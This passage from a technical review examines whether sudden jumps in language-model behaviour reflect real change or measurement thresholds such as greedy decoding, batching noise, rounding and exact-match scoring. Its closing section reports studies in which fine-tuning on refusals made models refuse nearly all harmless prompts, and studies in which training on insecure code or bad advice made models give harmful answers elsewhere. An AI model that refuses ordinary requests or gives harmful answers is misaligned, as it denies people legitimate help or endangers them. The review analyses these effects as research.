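The median margin was 2.31 nats, and only 39 prompts had a margin below 0.25. In the FP16 and BF16 setups without extra rounding, the prompts that changed were all among those 39. Stronger disturbances also changed prompts with wider margins. With 8-bit weights, four of the 23 prompts between 0.25 and 0.5 changed, as did three of the 62 between 0.5 and 1, but none of the 376 above 1. With extra rounding in the attention layers, ten of those 376 changed.

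A near-tie does not always flip, because the disturbance also has to favour the competitor. BF16 flipped nine of the 39 near-tied prompts. An evaluator who saw only the overall agreement of 98.2% would not know that nearly a quarter of the near-ties had flipped.

### Coarser weights

*Precision on Demand* disturbed the small model Qwen3-0.6B by storing its weights in eight bits and decoding with only the top four. This changed the greedy token at 3.79% of 36,724 steps. The gap between the top two logits predicted which steps would flip with an area under the ROC curve of 0.959, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped step had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 96% of the time. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, had an area of 0.928.

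The researchers also compared ways of choosing 15% of the steps to redo at eight bits. Choosing the steps with the smallest margins caught 94% of the flips, and choosing those with the highest entropy caught 78%. A random choice would catch 15%. Choosing the steps where rounding had actually changed the probabilities most caught only 84%, even with information that no practical method would have. The starting margin was therefore a better guide to flips than the size of the change, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie and a large one can leave the same token on top.

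These results come from one small model and one set of arithmetic problems, with simulated rounding. When the four-bit version wrote its own replies, they usually diverged from the eight-bit version's within the first few tokens. The four-bit version solved 55.3% of 150 problems and the eight-bit version solved 64.0%, a difference with a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Many flips evidently changed the wording but not the final answer.

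### Different answers at temperature zero

Even greedy decoding can give different replies to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in 2025 that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 distinct completions.

The variation comes from batching. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can change the last digits of the total, which changes the logits. Users normally can't control the batch size because it depends on what other people are sending.

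Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the effect of batching from other causes by running each text alone twice and then in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same tokens. With Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 flipped the chosen token at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 had a gap below 0.05 nats, although only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching caused 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Wu and Xu similarly found that changing the batch size from 1 to 50 in a larger model altered five of 500 first tokens, while repeated runs of an unchanged setup matched exactly.

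Low flip rates per step add up over a reply. After Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic, 53.8% of its replies had at least one difference between the two batch sizes, even though the replies averaged only 119 tokens.

The effect of batching also depends on text length, for reasons specific to the software. In one BF16 test, batching changed more than half of the logit gaps for 256-token texts and none for 512-token texts. A researcher could therefore get perfectly repeatable results in a trial run but not in the real evaluation if the text lengths differ.

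A single greedy run at each of two checkpoints can thus show a change of answer that training did not cause. Suppose A leads B by 0.03 nats at both checkpoints. If the server handles the second request in a different batch, the output may still change from A to B. Batching is unlikely to explain a change in the margin from +2 nats to −2, because in the BF16 measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B it moved the gap by more than 0.375 nats at only about one step in a thousand. Repeating each run at several batch sizes would expose flips caused by batching, and reading the margin would identify both these and flips caused by a large change in the margin.

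Numerical noise is a much less plausible explanation for a jump across a whole benchmark, because it tends to flip answers in both directions. In the earlier example from *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 19 of 100 arithmetic answers switched between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy barely changed (27% and 28%). For a behaviour rate to rise from 2% to 98%, most prompts would have to shift the same way.

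### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that give different answers at temperature zero to detect unannounced changes to the model behind a company's service. It defines a border input as a prompt for which two or more tokens share the highest logit.

Their theory considers a small change in the weights and asks how easily an observer could detect it by sampling the first token of the reply. The answer depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. When only two tokens are in contention, their formula reduces to

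$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{P(1-P)}{T^2}\,d^2$$

where $P$ is the probability of the leading token at temperature $T$, and $d$ is the rate at which the margin moves as the weights change. The table gives the factor $P(1-P)/T^2$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a given movement of the margin.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Lead of 0.1 nats | Lead of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
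| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | almost 0 |

If two tokens tie exactly, $P$ stays at one half, so the sensitivity grows without limit as the temperature falls. But if one token leads by any amount, the sensitivity eventually falls to zero, because $1-P$ shrinks faster than $T^2$. A lead of 0.1 nats makes the output very sensitive at a temperature of 0.1 but much less so at 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary, except for directions of weight change that keep the tied tokens level.

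The method finds border inputs without access to the logits. It sends random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. In tests on deliberately modified models, the method detected changes about as well as methods that require token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text.

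Coarse number formats make exact ties more common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that gaps in BF16 moved in steps of 0.0625 nats, so two slightly different scores can easily round to the same value. Many of the prompts probably produce near-ties in which the winning token changes from one request to the next because of batching.

A training step is also a small change in the weights, so when the top two options are nearly tied, it can flip the greedy answer while barely changing the margin. A researcher who selects prompts because their answers changed between two neighbouring checkpoints will therefore collect a disproportionate number of near-ties. The researcher would then learn little from these prompts about how much the model had changed on others.

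### Widening the margins

If near-ties make flips possible, a model with fewer near-ties should flip less often. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; g - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits, $g$ is the target gap between them, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches $g$. After fine-tuning, the researchers froze each version and disturbed its scores by changing the batch size from 1 to 32.

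| Target gap (nats) | Flips in about 30,000 steps | Median gap at a flip (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 0.125 | 35.94% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 34.65% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 33.51% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 33.06% |

The largest target reduced flips by 35% and cut the share of replies that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%. The remaining flips occurred at nearly the same gaps as before. The flip condition predicts this, since the penalty made near-ties rarer but did not change how far the hardware disturbed the logits.

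The loss of accuracy at the largest target was statistically significant (p = 0.023). A likely reason for the loss is that the penalty increases the lead of whichever candidate scores highest, whether or not it is correct.

An earlier version of the penalty instead rewarded the correct token's lead over its best competitor. It made near-ties more common, and the median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625 nats. The researchers explain that it raised correct tokens from third or seventh place until they were level with the top-ranked token. Training towards a new answer can therefore leave a model close to many margin crossings at once, so that a slight further shift in its scores would change many greedy tokens.

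*Progressive Cramming* widens margins by adjusting a single input vector, with the model's weights frozen, until the model reproduces a chosen text. With an older method that accepts a few errors, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when it was given the correct text up to each point. When the model generated the text by greedy decoding, average accuracy was 40%. The standard deviation across texts was 49 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most texts must have been either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong.

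Progressive cramming adds the text one token at a time and continues only while every token has a positive margin. In the main comparison, this raised greedy accuracy to 100%. But a positive margin is enough only if the arithmetic stays the same. This is why accuracy in the test described earlier rose from about 70% to nearly 100% only with a margin of more than 1 nat.

One vector also held less text when the margins were wider. Varying a temperature in the loss changed how far ahead each correct token had to be before the loss levelled off. For Pythia-1.4B, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average lead from about 1.2 to 7.1 nats and reduced the amount of text one vector could hold from 582 tokens to 169.

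### A gradual push

Activation steering lets a researcher increase a disturbance gradually, whereas rounding and batching give each logit one small shift. It adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations as the model runs. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built such a vector for reassurance in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts that offered a comforting reply (A) and an unsupportive one (B). They recorded the activations when the text ended by choosing A and when it ended by choosing B, then averaged the differences. They added the resulting vector at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ that they varied in small steps from negative to positive.

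The logit of A minus the logit of B rose continuously with $\alpha$. Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the reassurance vector had little effect, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered. The ranking of the tokens changed more abruptly, with supportive tokens overtaking the others near $\alpha = 0$. The threshold rule predicts both the smooth change in the score difference and the sudden change in rank.

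The match is suggestive, but Ismail and colleagues read the ranks at layer 4 and the logit difference at layer 6, both well before the final layer. These readings estimate which tokens the intermediate vector would score highest, so neither plot shows what greedy decoding would have produced. A switch near $\alpha = 0$ also suggests that the unsteered model was already close to a tie at layer 4, so even weak steering would be enough to cause it. Plotting the greedy token and its margin at the final layer, for the same values of $\alpha$, would have tested the rule directly.

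## Accuracy jumps re-examined with continuous measures

Language models also seem to gain whole abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Much of the evidence compares separately trained models of different sizes rather than checkpoints from one run, but it raises the same question of whether the scores jumped or only the recorded result did.

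### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule usually creates the jump. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises smoothly. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent,

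$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

If each token in a five-token answer is correct with probability $p$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 removes one wrong token on average each time. Accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3% to 17% and then to 59%, so the second step looks three times as large as the first.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on the addition of two four-digit numbers, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to give the right answer, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test problems, and on this larger test even the small models,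 which had seemed unable to add, scored above chance. Their accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts.

This effect differs from the greedy threshold. The curve $p^L$ describes sampled answers, and it is steep because the token probabilities are multiplied together. Greedy decoding adds a separate jump when the correct token becomes the most probable one. If all five correct tokens have a probability of 0.6, a sampled answer is entirely right about 8% of the time, but the greedy answer is always right. If each has 0.4 and a single competitor has 0.6, the greedy answer is always wrong.

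Token edit distance still depends on the greedy threshold, because it scores text the model has already decoded. On any one problem, the distance can change only by whole tokens, though averaging over many problems can hide these steps. The replotted curve therefore shows that exact match exaggerated the jump, but not that the underlying margins moved smoothly. The largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the data can't show what happened at sizes in between.

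Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The rules were exact match and "multiple choice grade", which awards a point when the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those rules, although BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways.

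Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). The jumps disappeared. The Brier score removes the threshold because it uses the probabilities themselves, whereas edit distance still depends on threshold crossings but counts more of them separately. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

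### Why the correct answer's probability is not enough

A smooth curve for the correct answer's probability doesn't show when the model will start choosing that answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right, with a margin of 0.69 nats, if the other three options share the remaining probability equally, but wrong, with a margin of −0.41 nats, if one of them has all of it.

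With four options whose probabilities add up to 1, the correct answer must win if its probability is above one half. It must lose if its probability is below one quarter, because some other option then has more than a quarter. Between those limits, the result depends on the strongest wrong option. The correct answer's probability can even rise while the model's choice changes from right to wrong, as in this invented example:

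| Quantity | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Probability of each remaining option | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Margin of the correct option (nats) | +0.18 | −0.32 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The Brier score barely moves, so it can't locate the crossing either.

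Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much wrong options matter across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the models' scores with the computing power used to train them. On the science questions of ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

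Much of the predictability therefore disappeared when the wrong options entered the calculation, before any threshold applied. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as computing power increased, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, which would amount to forecasting the margin between the options. They leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate.

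These correlations don't measure suddenness, because a score that jumped once and never fell back could still correlate strongly with computing power. The 2024 study explains why crossings are hard to predict, but doesn't establish that the margins moved smoothly.

### Grokking in a linear model

The effect of a cutoff is easiest to follow in a model with an exact solution. Grokking is a sudden rise in accuracy on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, reproduced it with a "student" that learns to match a fixed "teacher". Both models multiply each input by a weight and add the results.

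For new inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the student's error is also normally distributed, with a variance equal to the test loss $\mathcal{L}$. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff $\epsilon$. The test accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2\mathcal{L}}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which here gives the probability that the error lies within the cutoff. Accuracy is 8% when the test loss is 100 times the cutoff, 25% at ten times, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the cutoff. The loss falls smoothly throughout, and nothing special happens to the student as it passes these values.

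The rise comes late because training corrects the student fastest in the directions in which the training inputs vary most. Errors in the other directions add little to the training loss but count fully on new inputs, so the test loss lags behind. If $\lambda$ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the delay between training accuracy and test accuracy reaching 95% is approximately

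$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})\right)}{2\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

for $\lambda$ below 1 and a very small cutoff. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the delay about 80 times as long.

Moving the cutoff changes how large the gap between training and test accuracy appears. Suppose that at one training step the training loss is 0.0001 and the test loss is 0.01. The accuracy formula gives:

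| Cutoff on squared error | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 0.00001 | 25% | 2.5% |

The student seems to have learned the task with the first cutoff, memorised its training examples with the second, and learned little of the task or the examples with the third.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, showed the same dependence in an actual training run of a student network. When they plotted its accuracy with several cutoffs, the late jump appeared with some and not with others. The training and test losses followed each other closely throughout, so the delayed jump in that run came from how accuracy was measured.

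The original grokking experiments used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, and here the cutoff explains less. In a two-layer network that Kumar and colleagues trained on such a task, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell below that level only after 3,000 to 4,000 passes, when test accuracy also rose. A threshold therefore fits when test accuracy rose, but it doesn't explain why the test loss fell late. Kumar and colleagues attribute such delays to the network first fitting the examples with its initial internal features and only later learning better ones. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing a scale factor that controls how fast features change.

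Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, suggest that if late jumps generally follow an S-shaped curve, a thresholding mechanism like the one in the linear model may be responsible. The shape alone is weak evidence, because the softmax also produces an S-shaped curve. Their results also show that the threshold doesn't determine how steep the jump is. In both the linear model and a small neural network, jumps were gentler when the relative delay was longer. They explain this in the linear model by writing the slope of accuracy as the product of how fast the loss is falling and how sharply accuracy responds to the loss. The loss is falling more slowly when the threshold is crossed later.

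The linear model has no tokens or decoder, and its cutoff applies to squared error rather than a logit margin. Its closest counterpart in a language model is the greedy behaviour rate over a set of prompts, which is also the share of cases on one side of a cutoff. The linear model shows that smooth learning can produce a late jump, but it is not evidence about how margins move in a language model. Levi and colleagues describe the extension to softmax outputs as work in progress.

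### A tipping point that survives continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide some of the strongest evidence against the idea that scoring explains accuracy jumps in general. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch and compared each model's results on twelve benchmarks with its pre-training loss, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens.

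On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The shared threshold is striking because the tasks differ so much.

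To test the mirage argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The tipping point remained in both. Before the tipping point, the Brier score fell but stayed at or above 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. The early fall could therefore come from a model that stops favouring particular answer letters without learning which answers are right.

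Neither measure contains a threshold, and the softmax can't explain the flat stretch. When four options are equally likely, raising the correct option's logit by 0.1 nats lifts its probability from 0.25 to 0.27. So if the models had been drifting steadily towards the correct answers, the average probability should have risen from the start, although drifts in opposite directions on different questions could have cancelled out.

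However, these measures are not the margin that decides each answer, so they don't show when individual answers changed. At the tipping point, scores that had been flat began to climb gradually. In a readout effect, scores would drift for a long time before the output suddenly changed. The result is good evidence that improvement on these exams started late, but not that any margin jumped. For GSM8K, Du and colleagues report only exact match on the final answer, so the scoring rule may account for more of the delay there.

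Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tasks improved later because they are harder. Another possible explanation is that the models had to learn the multiple-choice format before they could use what they knew. As evidence against this, Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning.

### Two clusters across random seeds

A jump between two separately trained models may also come from chance. A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each model size. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successful models and one of failures.

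As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result, which works like a majority vote, jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a similar jump if the smaller model is in the failing cluster and the larger one is in the successful cluster.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure, so exact-match scoring alone did not produce them. For each problem, they gave the model the correct text up to each token and took the largest loss on any token. They then averaged these values over the test set.

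This measure has no threshold and is closely related to the smallest margin in the answer. If the largest token loss on a problem is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), every correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must produce the whole answer. Above that level, whether it does depends on the probabilities of the competing tokens, which can't be determined from the loss.

A continuous measure can still create a cluster by compressing part of its range. When only two tokens compete, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost zero for any large positive margin. If margins across seeds were spread evenly between −10 and +10 nats, 40% of runs would have a loss below 0.13, and the rest would have losses spread between 0.13 and about 10. A group of successful runs near zero loss is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in the margins than it looks. Plotting the smallest margin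 for each seed would avoid the problem.

Their experiment on MMLU is less open to this objection. They took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to give a valid option. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, every run reached about that level.

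MMLU losses also formed two clusters at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). A model that guesses among four options assigns the correct one a probability of about 1/4, where the loss changes almost in proportion to the log-odds. Compression near zero loss is therefore unlikely to have produced these clusters. They mainly separate models that learned to give a valid answer from models that did not, so they are evidence about answer format more than subject knowledge.

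Both experiments compare finished models, which could form two clusters at the end of training even if every run changed gradually. The results show that real differences in scores can cause a jump between model sizes, but not that any single model's margin changed suddenly during training.

### Simultaneous breaks in a small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed individual runs. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and checked each word against the vocabulary of the training text. Several measures changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The number of different invalid words peaked and then fell sharply, and the average length of valid words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5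 characters. Two measures of how evenly valid and invalid words were distributed also changed, while the training and validation losses did not change abruptly.

Hong and Hong argue that when several continuous measures change suddenly together, the change can't be an artefact of scoring. But they calculated every measure from decoded text, and they describe the decoding as greedy unless otherwise noted. The measures are therefore taken after two thresholds, the greedy choice of each token and a rule that counts a word as valid only if every letter is right.

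In their example, "you" became much more common around the transition, while the fragments "y" and "yo" declined. Greedy text would change in this way if "o" overtook a space as the most likely character after "y", and "u" overtook a space after "yo". Those crossings would produce longer words, fewer fragments and a different vocabulary, even if the scores had drifted smoothly.

The measures are also less independent than they seem. One of them, the index of dispersion, is the variance of the number of valid words in a 21-word window, divided by the mean. If each word is valid with probability $q$, independently of the others, this ratio is $1-q$ for valid words and $q$ for invalid ones. As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for valid words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for invalid words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A rising share of valid words is therefore enough to produce the kind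 of exchange that Hong and Hong interpret as a sign of reorganisation. This calculation does not explain why the ratio for valid words briefly moved back towards 1 during the transition.

The smooth losses are compatible with a readout effect but don't prove one, because an average over all characters could hide a jump in a few important margins. Recording the margin between "o" and a space as the character after "y" at the same checkpoints would help distinguish the two explanations.

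### Which jumps the readout explains

Recent surveys treat the dispute as unresolved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while others persist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, also leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

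Their survey includes a clearer case of a sudden change in the scores themselves. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that help it continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C A B" it predicts "C". Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a longer context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th, which involves no decoding or counting of correct answers. In the models they studied, this difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the induction heads were forming.

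Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to make it easier for the heads to form. The change then came earlier in deeper models, and one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed. This is good evidence that the formation of the heads caused the change. Individual heads may still develop smoothly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

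The readout explains the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice grades, the late jump in accuracy in linear models, and much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's addition. It does not explain the late fall in test loss in modular arithmetic, the delayed start of improvement on MMLU and C-Eval, the two clusters of MMLU loss across seeds, or the change that accompanies induction heads. It may or may not explain the breaks in Hong and Hong's small transformer.

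Even where the readout causes the jump, the evidence concerns scoring rules more than greedy decoding. Multiple choice grade compares only the listed options, exact match produces a steep curve even for sampled answers, and the linear model has no decoder. None of these experiments tracked the logit margin of the token the model would have produced, so they support the general argument about thresholds but don't test it for greedy output.

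## Sudden changes reported in refusal and misalignment training

Some of the most abrupt changes in fine-tuning concern safety. Within a few steps, a model may begin to refuse every request or give harmful answers on subjects its fine-tuning data didn't cover. The measurement method could have produced such a jump, depending on how the researchers decoded the replies, how many they collected, how far apart the checkpoints were and how a grader classified each reply.

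### Training on refusals alone

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that can write Arabic only on refusals of harmful requests. They tested each checkpoint on 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, and a grading model labelled every reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that three of the five models each refused.

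| Step | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| 15 | 100.0% | 38.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 65.6% | 37.8% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 78.7% | 68.8% |
| 30 | 100.0% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The other two models jumped in the same interval as Llama, ALLaM from 30.0% to 99.9% and Fanar from 46.3% to 96.0%. The interval was five steps of 32 examples each, or only 160 examples.

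Llama's jump and the smaller Qwen model's climb may differ mainly in speed. With checkpoints only at steps 10 and 30, the Qwen model would have seemed to jump from 15.7% to 82.8%. The intervals between checkpoints also represented unequal amounts of training, because the learning rate rose to its full value over the first five steps. Roughly two-thirds of the cumulative learning rate in the first ten steps therefore came after step 5.

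The smaller Qwen model's results suggest that training pushed it towards refusal in general. By step 20, the log-odds of its average refusal rate had risen by 1.8 nats on harmless prompts and 2.2 nats on harmful ones. Harmful prompts reached near-total refusal first largely because they started closer to it. The larger Qwen model's results fit this explanation less well, since its log-odds rose by about 3 nats on harmless prompts and 5 nats on harmful ones.

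Zbib and colleagues do not report the decoding rule, and the interpretation of Llama's jump depends on it. If they sampled at temperature 1, Llama's scores must have moved very quickly, because the log-odds of its average refusal rate rose by at least 8.6 nats between steps 5 and 10. In the smaller Qwen model, the same quantity rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 nats in each five-step interval from step 5 to step 30.

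If decoding was greedy, a smaller movement could have been enough to produce the jump. Between steps 5 and 10, by the earlier formula for a set of prompts, Llama's mean margin moved by about 3.9 times the spread of the margins, which is about 2 nats if the spread is 0.5 nats and 12 nats if it is 3. In the first five steps it moved by only 0.6 times the spread. Even after allowing for the lower learning rate at the start, the drift was about three times as fast between steps 5 and 10. The calculation is rough because it relies on the far tail of a normal distribution, but it suggests that a constant drift would not explain the jump even under greedy decoding.

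Grading errors are too small to explain the rise in Llama's refusal rate. The rate rose by more than 70 percentage points, while the grading model disagreed with human labels on 11.3% of 300 audited replies.

It is unclear whether Llama's jump is a readout effect. Finding out would require the decoding rule and the refusal margin of each harmless prompt at every step from 5 to 10. GradShield's curves, which cover the loss of refusals, show that researchers can record such scores during fine-tuning.

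### How researchers measure emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws and found that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers later produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice.

Three studies measured misalignment at different points in training or at different levels of training loss. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, related misalignment to training loss. The table compares their methods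 with those of the refusal study.

| Study | Decoding | Prompts and replies | Spacing of measurements | Grader's cutoff | Continuous measure without decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zbib and colleagues | Not reported | 12,077 prompts | 5 steps up to step 30 | Refusal or not | None during training |
| Rao and colleagues | Temperature 1 | 8 questions, 50 replies each | Every 25th checkpoint | Alignment below 30 and coherence above 50, out of 100 | Adapter weights and gradients |
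| Schreiber and Goldstein | Temperature 1 | 240 prompts, 3 replies each | 5 steps | None; average score from 0 to 10 | None for misalignment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Temperature 1 | 24 to 320 questions, 50 or 100 replies each | Plotted by loss, not by step | None; average score from 0 to 100 | Training loss |

### What sampling rules out

Greedy decoding cannot cause a jump in a rate sampled at temperature 1. A tiny change in the logits changes the sampled probabilities only slightly, so a large jump requires a substantial change. If one token decides the behaviour, raising its rate from 2% to 40% requires its logit to rise by 3.5 nats relative to the other tokens' logits. In a long reply, many small changes can add up to the same amount. For example, if a harmful reply of 100 tokens gains 0.035 nats in log-probability at each token, it gains 3.5 nats in total. A sampled rate can therefore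 change faster than any single margin, but there is no threshold at which it must jump.

Sampling can still make a steady drift look like a sudden onset. For example, the log-odds of a harmful reply might start at −8 and rise by 0.4 nats per step.

| Step | Log-odds of a harmful reply (nats) | Rate of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
| 8 | −4.8 | 0.8% |
| 16 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 24 | +1.6 | 83% |

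The log-odds rise by 3.2 nats in every eight steps, but the rate hardly changes in the first eight.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a curve of this general shape in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the model trained on insecure code scored for alignment than the one trained on secure code. In one run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, reaching 3.06 points on a ten-point scale. By step 8, the model trained on insecure code had already acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code.

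They conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned its task. That may be right, and stopping early did preserve most of the task performance. But the log-odds of a very rare behaviour can rise by several nats before it appears in 720 sampled replies, so training could have been making harmful replies more likely from the first step.

The onset they measure also depends on sample size. They define the last safe checkpoint as the latest one without a statistically significant difference between the two versions, so collecting more replies could move the onset earlier. The onset also varied between two runs of Qwen3-235B with different random seeds, with the last safe checkpoint at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other.

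The researchers sampled the replies and averaged their scores, so neither greedy decoding nor a grader's cutoff can explain the DeepSeek curve. The shape of the sampling curve might still explain it, but checking this would require the log-probabilities of harmful and harmless replies at the same checkpoints.

### Graders' cutoffs

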